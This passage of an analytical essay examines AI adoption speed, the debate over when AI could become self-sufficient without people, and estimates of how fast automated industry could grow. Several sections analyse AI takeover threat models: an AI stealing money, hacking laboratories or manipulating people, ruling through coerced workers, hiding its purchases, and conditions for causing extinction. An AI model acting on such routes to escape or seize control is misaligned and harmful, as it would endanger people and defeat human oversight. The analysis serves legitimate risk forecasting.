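The schedule depends on the number of patients treated, so at 20 patients a day the AI would reach the last stage in 25 days. That is much faster than the decades in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but acne cream is an easy first case. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, a standard statistical rule puts the true risk below about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for a cream, but for a medicine that could kill, regulators might want to rule out a risk of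 one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 patients without a death. At 20 patients a day, this would take about four years. Treating 1,000 a day would cut the wait to a month, but would expose far more people before regulators knew whether the AI was safe.

Better AI would not shorten this wait much, because the regulators need evidence about the AI beyond its own claims. They could relax the standard, though, and a state might do so if it saw its neighbours getting cheap medical care.

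### Would AI spread faster than electricity?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra describes why sceptics are so hard to persuade. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, even as electricity, radio, television and computers arrived. People who expected a boom from each of these were wrong, so the sceptics assume that people who expect one from AI are making the same mistake. Cotra replies that growth did accelerate over the longer run, above all during the Industrial Revolution. Electricity doesn't fit the sceptics' story perfectly either, because manufacturing productivity did surge, though about 40 years after Edison's first power stations.

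AI also differs from those technologies in that it might help with the reorganising. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts David's view that electrification had to wait for a body of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers, who worked out the details in many kinds of factory. An AI may be able to redesign an office itself, and millions of copies could share what the first one learned. The owner would still have to agree to the new plan, and so would managers whose jobs it might abolish.

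Binder argues that AI workers will spread more like skilled employees than like machinery. A firm does not rebuild its offices when it hires an accountant, because the accountant learns how the firm works. Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms using AI rent it from outside providers, so they have little equipment to buy. But the comparison holds only if an AI can learn a job as a new employee does. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence listed learning on the job and long-term memory among the things AI agents still did worse than people, and Luna, the forgetful AI shop manager, is an example. A firm would also have to reorganise if it hired a thousand excellent accountants on the same day, however quickly each learned.

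David saw a further obstacle for computers that probably applies to AI too. Old factories eventually wore out, and their owners had to replace them. A firm's records and procedures don't wear out, so the firm may never have to replace them unless competition forces it to. A new firm with no old procedures can build everything around AI, like the firm in the example that had no steam mill. It would then have to win customers from established companies, which usually takes years.

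Binder grants that slow adoption and regulation could delay rapid growth, but doubts they could stop it. He argues that if one country banned automated factories, production would move to another. He also estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which would make a ban very expensive. He calls a few years' delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The comparison is reasonable for predicting a date, but a few years' delay would also give people time to react.

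### Takeoffs that would not wait for adoption

The organisational version of the objection is strongest for changes that have to pass through millions of ordinary businesses, hospitals and government offices. Because these organisations would have to change first, a sudden jump in world output within months is very unlikely. The same delay would slow any takeover that depends, like the one Karnofsky describes, on owners putting AIs to work throughout the economy.

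AI companies are the most important exception. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. These companies face little regulation, and their staff like new tools. If a supplier is slow to change, they can try to take over its part of the work. The eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic suggests that research teams can change their habits quickly. Chip factories will probably be harder, because they need expensive equipment and much tacit knowledge. So the objection hardly applies to a software intelligence explosion, in which only the organisation that built the AI has to change.

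Governments can also reorganise quickly when they feel threatened. In February 1942 American car makers stopped building civilian cars, and they spent the rest of the war making tanks, aircraft and other military equipment. Their factories had not worn out, but the government had banned civilian car production and was paying for the change. An army that feared a rival's AI might likewise give its own system authority over weapons or intelligence before it had much evidence that the system was reliable.

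An AI that broke the rules would not need anyone to adopt it officially. Utah's limits bind Nolla Health because the company could lose its permission, but they would not stop an AI that stole money, broke into a laboratory's computers or manipulated people into helping it. Slow adoption would still hinder such an AI, because there would be fewer automated factories to hijack and fewer officials used to doing what an AI told them.

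## What would AI need in order to survive without people?

An AI that gained influence by using people and their machines would still depend on them afterwards. If it killed the people who ran its power stations and chip factories, it would destroy itself too.

Timothy B. Lee argued in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that AI depends on people to maintain its infrastructure. Large staffs constantly fix electricity and phone networks, though most of us think of these systems as automatic. Lee wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI that relied on it. Few robots could mend an overhead power line or replace a failed server, and people had to repair the robots too. He concluded that an AI takeover would take decades and that people would have plenty of time to change course.

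This is the dependence version of the objection. How reassuring it is depends on how long AI continues to need people and what it could do in the meantime.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone for when AI stops depending on people. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The population includes the AIs' chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that keep everything running. Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", which is so vague that people already argue about whether AI has reached it.

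Her definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. Suppose an AI could run power stations through robots, but people still did the work. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and install the robots before the electricity failed, so it would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra expects such gaps to close quickly, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate whatever they can.

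The chain of work that she describes in Planned Obsolescence has roughly these links:

| Link | What the machines would have to do |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations and build new ones |
| Repair | Replace failed servers, pumps, cables and robot parts |
| Mining | Dig up very pure quartz and other minerals, and refine them |
| Wafers | Turn silicon into thin, almost flawless discs |
| Lithography | Print circuits on the discs with light |
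| Construction | Put up buildings for the chips, then wire and cool them |
| Robots | Make the robots that do all this work |

Each part of AI's supply chain depends on many other suppliers. Globaia's interactive map *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* traces the chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies. The most advanced lithography machines, for example, come from the Dutch company ASML. An AI that controlled only ASML's factory could not make one, because it would also need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany.

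Mining and refining are just as hard to gather in one place. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. Data centres could account for more than a tenth of all gallium demand, and China restricted gallium exports in 2023. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* points out that data centres also need electricians, pipefitters and welders to wire, cool and start them up. The United States already has too few of these workers.

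Continuing to grow for centuries would be much harder for the AIs than outliving humanity by a few decades. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves from solar storms that could damage power grids.

### What the machines would inherit

Unlike Gloor's Stone Age machine, which started with nothing, AIs that survived humanity would have every chip, solar panel, vehicle and spare part that people left behind, so they would not need to make new chips right away.

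If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. If better algorithms also tripled the number of AIs per chip each year, as they roughly have in recent years, the AI population would grow 2.7-fold in the first year. Cotra accepts that AIs might multiply this way at first, but expects them to run out of software improvements eventually.

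Without people, AIs would lose electricity long before their chips wore out, since chips could last ten years. Solar panels and some hydroelectric dams might run unattended for months or longer, but a large grid needs constant balancing and repair. An AI could prepare by giving one data centre its own power station, a store of parts and enough robots to fit them.

Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would die with us. The requirement is actually somewhat weaker, because they could become self-sufficient afterward if they did so before the equipment people left behind wore out. But relying on this would be very risky for an AI, since its survival would depend on repairs it had never done.

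### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides progress toward full automation into stages by how much output an industry would lose without its people. Farming would still lose 100%. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, and we would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each produce much less without the other.

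Cotra names three thresholds:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines can produce something without people, however little.
- **Parity** is the point at which losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which output would rise if the people left.

Suppose that a farm's workers can grow 100 tonnes of grain with ordinary machinery and no AI. The thresholds might then look like this:

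| Stage | People and AIs together | AIs without people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 110 tonnes | 0 |
| Adequacy | 120 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| Parity | 200 tonnes | Just over 100 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 300 tonnes | Just over 300 tonnes |

Chess has already passed the last threshold. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible for each dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner would only add to the cost.

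Adequacy is not quite enough for self-sufficiency. A factory that made one chip a week without people would be adequate, but the AIs would still die out if ten chips a week wore out.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power stations. In April 2026 she expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not have been "totally shocked" if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years. AI companies would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expected supremacy within a year of parity.

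Production comes last in her sequence. She thinks the AIs produced by this research would need far less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that production would then pass its three thresholds mainly through "rolling out AI to enough places" and making enough machines for it to operate. This is the weakest step in the sequence, because a company can copy an AI in minutes but has to build every robot.

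AIs may also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just do it. The threshold for adequacy is unclear too. For example, it is debatable whether Sol's small gain in Epoch AI's test counts as progress in AI research.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Lee debated AI self-sufficiency in Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thought it was more likely than not within ten years, and in January she had written that it might come within five. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

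Other recent forecasts vary just as widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Neither milestone is the same as Cotra's, but full automation is probably close to hers.

Cotra's ten-year figure assumes that companies automate physical and mental work at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Lee has learned from years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots that things in the physical world always take longer than people expect. Brooks agrees, writing that it is "orders of magnitude harder" to make a machine work at scale than to satisfy the first few dozen customers.

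### Robots that repair robots

Lee's first reason for doubt is durability. He says a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A cut finger also heals, and engineers have no equivalent for robots.

Frequent breakdowns would not be fatal in themselves. Suppose that a robot works for *T* days between breakdowns, and that each repair takes *d* days of robot labour, including the work of making new parts. Repairs then take up a share *d*/*T* of all the work the robots do. For robots that break down once a week:

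| Robot labour per repair | Share of all work |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% |
| 5 days | 71% |
| More than 7 days | Over 100%, so the robots die out |

A worn motor is a small problem if a robot can replace it in an hour, but a large one if the new motor needs special magnets made with materials from a mine and a refinery that also depend on robots. Lee himself said that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week.

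The number of robots therefore matters a great deal. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable humanoids will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if good robots already existed and production were doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing is predictable once such a trend has started.

If companies make about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production each year, they will have made five million by 2032 and 100 million by 2036, ignoring any that wear out. Cotra thinks that millions of bodies could sustain an AI population of reasonable size, so this growth would easily fit her forecast. But today's robots are not good enough for the work, so growth in the production of capable robots may not have started.

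### The last 1% of the work

Lee also expects companies to use robots for 95 to 99% of many jobs and keep hiring people for the rest. He expects this because a robot bolted to a factory floor is usually cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid, and can do most of a job if a person puts a box of parts beside it.

The remaining work would be scattered around the world. Somebody would have to climb a telephone pole in one place and crawl under a building in another. If a chip factory needed a mineral from Chile, somebody would have to be at the mine there when the machinery jammed.

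Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn the remaining tasks together. Programmers wrote separate programs to automate arithmetic and chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because they trained on a very broad mixture of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern as language models. She may be right, but robots still lack data on that scale.

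Cost may be a bigger obstacle to full automation than technical ability. If a machine that could do the last 1% of a job cost $2 million and saved a wage of $50,000 a year, it would take 40 years to pay for itself, so the owner would keep the worker. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, made a similar point about obscure suppliers, which have less reason to automate than chip makers do. Profit alone might never produce self-sufficient AI, but an AI that wanted independence could pay for machines that no business would buy. It would first need the money and a way to place the orders without arousing suspicion.

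### What chip workers know

To illustrate tacit knowledge, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra gave two answers. The first is that chip companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge before any such disaster, because automating the work is profitable. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

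Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace workers in chip factories. He thought the factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people largely to fix machines that go wrong, so replacing the staff might save wages without making many more chips. Cotra and Collier replied that the larger gain would come from building new factories. Cotra said that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply, and Collier added that a shortage of trained people holds back attempts to build factories in the United States. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that what they lacked was Taiwanese expertise, which a robot would lack too.

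Trial and error would be slow if AIs had to wait for finished chips. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so ten attempts in a row would take about two and a half years. Engineers shorten the wait by measuring wafers between manufacturing steps, but they need to know what to measure.

The Polar Inuit's loss of kayak-making shows how long such a gap in knowledge can last, and a kayak is much simpler than a chip. But once one AI had learned a technician's skill, all the others could have an exact copy. The hard part would be learning it the first time, ideally while the technicians were still there to correct mistakes. So Lee's thought experiment is convincing about an AI that suddenly lost its human helpers, but less so about one that had worked beside them for ten years.

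### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted. The figure includes miners, power-station crews and builders as well as staff in chip factories and data centres.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of people needed could fall before it reaches zero. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people without special skills, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could tell them what to do. Lee accepted that this could work a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, but said it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. Cotra then suggested millions of robots with only thousands of people in supporting roles. Lee still said no, although he admitted he did not know the real number.

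A rough calculation supports Lee, at least for an economy like today's. A site that needs one person on duty at all hours needs about four workers, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40. If the economy had 20,000 such mines, power stations, factories and repair depots, they would need more than 80,000 workers, who would in turn need other people to provide their food, medicine and homes. To manage with 10,000 people, an AI would need a supply chain with fewer than 2,500 such sites. This is conceivable, because an economy that existed only to sustain AIs could drop most of what people buy.

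The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could break free. Cotra points out that once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, a few willing defectors or coerced workers might be enough for a takeover. Tens of millions would be much harder to recruit or guard.

### Harm, control and independence

An AI could cause great harm or gain control over people while still depending on them. Lasting independence would take much more than either.

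| Outcome | What the AI would need | Must it be self-sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Great harm | Access to something dangerous | No |
| Control while dependent | A way to make people obey, or to make them want to | No |
| Lasting independence | The whole chain, from mines to robots | Yes |

An AI that didn't value its own survival could start a war or release a disease and then shut down with the power grid, but killing everyone would be harder. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that his team studied whether an AI could do it and concluded that even the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

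Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to intend extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed to kill the survivors. But not all of the team's own examples require the last. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and they would stay in the air for centuries after the AI had stopped working. However, making that much gas would be a vast industrial project that would be hard to hide.

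*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. The bombing worked partly because a German army had already invaded and could destroy the next city too, so an AI would need an equally believable threat. The Germans then depended on the people they controlled, ruling for years through Dutch officials and living off Dutch farms and factories.

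*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* likewise argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by forcing people to work for it, but would need robots if there were no people. Cotra also thinks that AIs could hold secure control while people still did essential physical work.

Forecast timelines for AI taking control can therefore be much shorter than those for AI becoming self-sufficient. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that, unless developers slow down, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Someone could accept that estimate and still agree with Lee that self-sufficiency is fifty years away.

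In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that stories about extinction explain misaligned AI at length but cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. This is a good argument against AI becoming independent of people by 2030, but it does little to rule out AI taking control by then or becoming independent later.

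Lee's 2023 claim that people would have plenty of time has the same weakness. An AI's dependence on people would give them a way to resist, since a strike at one essential link could stop the whole chain. But the workers would have to recognise the danger, trust one another to act and be willing to lose their own electricity. In the debate, Lee said he hoped people would not put up with an AI that ran society through their earpieces. He may be right, but his forecast about robots doesn't support that hope.

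### What would change their minds?

Cotra considers self-sufficient AI within ten years at least five times as likely as Lee does, while Lee considers its absence only about twice as likely as Cotra does. Its arrival by then would therefore support Cotra's forecast more strongly than its absence would support Lee's. Both would rather look for evidence in the next two or three years.

Cotra wants to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies are making. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer, but she would still allow for a shortcut through nanotechnology.

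Most of all, she wants someone to map the whole AI production chain and record what people and robots do at each step. Researchers could then estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time. If automation did not spread through the chain in some form, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought.

Lee will watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do and, above all, what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they were not very good.

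Cotra and Lee could still read the same evidence differently. If robots bolted to the floor took over most of the work in chip factories but humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

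## How fast could automated industry grow?

If robots could do every job in the chain from mines to chip factories, they could build more robots and factories, which would build still more. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this an industrial explosion. Its speed determines how long the bootstrapping gap would last for an AI that had the right skills but too few machines. A useful measure of that speed is the robot doubling time, the time a stock of robots and other machines would need to double itself. Many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

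Estimates of the robot doubling time apply only once machines can do all the work. They don't predict when that will happen, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

### Why industry would start later

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the software one, because AI will probably master mental work before physical work. They point out that data about physical work is scarce, that AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than running an economy, and that software can do this research without dealing with the physical world.

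They expect industry to grow more slowly too, partly because robot technology improves more slowly. They guess that robots take one to four years to become twice as efficient, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Each round of growth also takes longer, because even a company with a perfect design would need years to build millions of robots.

The industrial loop is more dependable in one respect, though. Factories that build factories can keep growing at the same rate without new ideas, as long as they have enough materials and energy, whereas software progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down if good ideas become too hard to find. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software.

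### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how long today's factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment. They give US manufacturing output in 2022 as $2.6 billion and the capital that produced it as $5.4 billion, but both figures must be in trillions. According to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), which republishes data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the output was $2.67 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, also based on the Bureau's data, lists $458 billion of capital for the construction industry alone. The slip doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio:

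$5.4 trillion / $2.67 trillion per year = about 2 years

The calculation may overstate the speed of growth, because it ignores the cost of labour and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

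Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They then lengthen this estimate, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Owners typically spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself in one year, so the factory's share of the price would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. But AI could do the office and engineering work that may account for half the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back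 to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar rightly trust this second method less. The $240,000 is what an employer would pay for the work, but a robot can't turn work into more robots without steel, motors and machine tools. Their overall conclusion is also less definite than "one year". In the main text they estimate that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but they end the appendix with "a few years".

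For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but those industries could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do.

### An economy that copies itself

A factory also depends on mines, power stations and roads, which would have to grow with it. Binder accounts for these with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann.

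A simple model economy contains only machines and steel. A machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Nothing wears out, and new machines start work the following year.

With 100 machines, the best plan is to put 50 in workshops and 50 in steelworks. The steelworks make 1,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the workshops to build 100 machines. The economy then has 200 machines, and it can keep doubling every year. With any other split, either steel or workshop capacity would run short.

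In a real economy, the following must hold for every product at once:

output − inputs used up − replacements for worn-out capital = growth rate × capital

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate at which this is possible if people consume nothing and reinvest everything. Binder calculated it from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and AI replaced all workers but that production methods otherwise stayed the same. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of the industries and gives growth rates that correspond to these doubling times in years:

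| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Each row adds to the one above. An automated economy could double about once a year, or in under two years with construction delays, but only if people reinvested nearly everything. The cost of robots and computing makes little difference because they are a small part of the capital an economy needs. If both cost ten times as much, the around-the-clock doubling time in the second row would rise only from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

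The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but much of the material arrives late in the work, so the average delay is about half the building time. The doubling time is not very sensitive to the delay for buildings. Raising that delay to an average of two years would give a doubling time of about 17 months, before any increase in mining costs.

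### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy is badly arranged for this kind of growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 5% to 20%. The steel economy illustrates the problem if 90 of its 100 machines start in workshops and can't move:

| Start of year | In workshops | In steelworks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
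| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 360 |

In the first year, the economy has only enough steel to build 20 machines. Its first doubling takes more than two years, but after that it can double every year.

Binder worked through the same problem for 71 groups of industries in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He measured the economy's size by its energy production, because everything requires energy and supply is slow to expand. With today's factory hours and no construction delays, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. Running everything around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it back to about four. In the around-the-clock case without delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds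 of millions by the eighth.

He also considers a simpler case, in which investors build a separate automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. The equation has the same form as the leverage model, with outside investment as *h*. If investors put in 13% of US output each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year, it still doubles in about twelve years.

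These figures are rough estimates of the bootstrapping gap once machines can do all the work. With broad support, an automated economy could rival the existing one in about five years. An AI with a few rich backers would need over a decade to build an economy that size, though it could become dangerous or self-sufficient with a much smaller one.

A lead of a few years could also be decisive between countries. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Binder thinks this would push governments to reinvest most of their output.

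A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little evidence about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because Binder's model has a planner who always knows which industries to expand, whereas real investors would guess wrong, compete for the same machines and wait for permits.

### Would growth keep accelerating?

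Production usually gets cheaper with experience. If robots became twice as easy to make, their number could grow twice as fast. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve:

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Computer hardware and similar products | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| The whole economy | 3 |

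Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need one to five doublings to halve their doubling time. If they need three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Growth would become infinite within six years, so some physical limit would have to stop it first.

They think that limit might be a doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They estimate that the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times the number built at the time of writing, which would take 30 doublings. The world economy has doubled fewer than ten times since 1700, so nobody knows whether costs would keep falling in the same way.

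Construction delays would also matter more as growth sped up. In a one-product economy where new capital takes *τ* years to start work, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *re*^(−*gτ*)

where *r* is the growth rate without any delay. Suppose that *τ* is six months. If *r* is 1, capital doubles in about 12 months instead of 8. If *r* is 10, it doubles in about three months instead of 25 days. Machines ten times as productive therefore make the economy grow less than four times as fast, unless construction gets quicker too.

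In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a redesigned economy could double in four to eight months, even without new inventions. It would need no offices, could use cheaper machines that wore out sooner, and might revive old production methods. The von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive equipment. If robots made labour almost free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better investment than a modern one with five. Binder calls these changes a "grab bag" with large uncertainties, and nobody has tried to run such an economy.

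### What could run short?

Oil is the clearest natural limit. Binder estimates that building four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining reserves. His calculations imply that, with factories running around the clock, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years and a nuclear-powered one in about 1.4, compared with 0.9 for today's mix of fuels. But the solar case includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder acknowledges is not enough.

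Solar panels also take time to generate as much energy as it took to make them, which limits how fast a solar economy can grow. A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that this need not always take as long as a year, because duckweed, a tiny water plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Duckweed is evidence of what future technology might achieve, but it doesn't show how quickly the panels available at the start could generate that energy.

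Metals limit growth less. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now, and Binder expects about 0.15% in an economy ten times today's size. Below roughly 0.1%, extracting copper could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Mining is also only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost slow growth very little.

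Advanced chips may be a more serious problem. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he accepted that his tables might obscure the problem because they combine chips with other products. An industry's share of spending is a poor guide to how fast it can grow. Lithography machines are a tiny part of the world economy, but a shortage of them could delay production of the computers that every robot needs.

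Binder is less worried about jobs that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, all the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. By the same reasoning, Lee's last 1% of human work would allow hundredfold growth. AI would still depend on people, but this wouldn't slow growth much, provided those people were willing to work and could get to the right mines and factories.

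### Why other models are slower

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example with a much longer delay. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, can be far harder for computers than mathematics. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as many calculations as an hour of mental work, and the world's computing power grows by 22% a year. AI can take over the mental task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92.

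Most of that delay comes from a mistake in the units. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing power as about 10^22 calculations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year, about 30 million times too few. The example also has only about half a million full-time workers. Changing the assumptions one after another gives very different dates:

| Assumptions | Physical task automated after |
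|---|---|
| Bara's original figures | 92 years |
| With the units corrected | 6 years |
| And with three billion workers | 49 years |
| And with computing power doubling every year | 14 years |

Bara's 22% growth figure looks low. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, although this doesn't measure the world's total computing. A larger problem is that the model leaves out robots. It treats computing as the only thing AI needs for physical work, so even the corrected dates don't include the time needed to build machines.

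*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) starts with a scenario in which people organise all production and the number of humanoids rises from 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. If the same trend continued, there would be about four billion humanoids in 2100, compared with ten billion people.

For there to be as many humanoid robots as people by 2050, the number of robots would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years, doubling about every 15 months. That is close to Binder's rate for an automated economy with construction delays, so by his figures, matching the human population by 2050 would be physically conceivable if such growth could start immediately.

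The models differ mainly in how much robots help to build more robots. Zaccone and colleagues illustrate this help with a contribution of about 4% a year starting in 2050, and humanoids then catch up with people between 2083 and 2100. In a test they call "deliberately extreme", the contribution starts in 2035 at about 20% a year, and humanoids catch up by 2050. The comparable figure in Binder's around-the-clock economy is 59%. Zaccone and colleagues chose their values to explore the model, and nobody has measured the real contribution.

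Engineers could eventually test whether automated industry can sustain its own growth. It can do so only if each robot adds more than one new robot before it wears out. If robots last five years, for example, each must add more than a fifth of a robot per year.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that AI must learn each task from data that people and machines produce while working. In their basic model, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. For example, the share of tasks that people do might fall to 10% after ten years but take a hundred years to reach 1%. Growth still becomes explosive when they add capital accumulation to the model, so automation can take a long time to finish without keeping growth slow.

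The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts depend on knife-edge assumptions. In a simple growth model, output is proportional to *K*^*α*, where *K* is capital. If *α* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If *α* is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows, and if it is higher, growth accelerates without limit.

This is a good objection to forecasts of endless growth, but a weaker one to forecasts for the first decade or two. If *α* is 0.9, the growth rate halves only after capital has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its original size. If *α* is one third, a common value for an economy that still needs human workers, growth slows by more than a third after just one doubling. So the forecast depends less on whether *α* is exactly 1 than on whether robots can replace workers.

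### Industry in the Second World War

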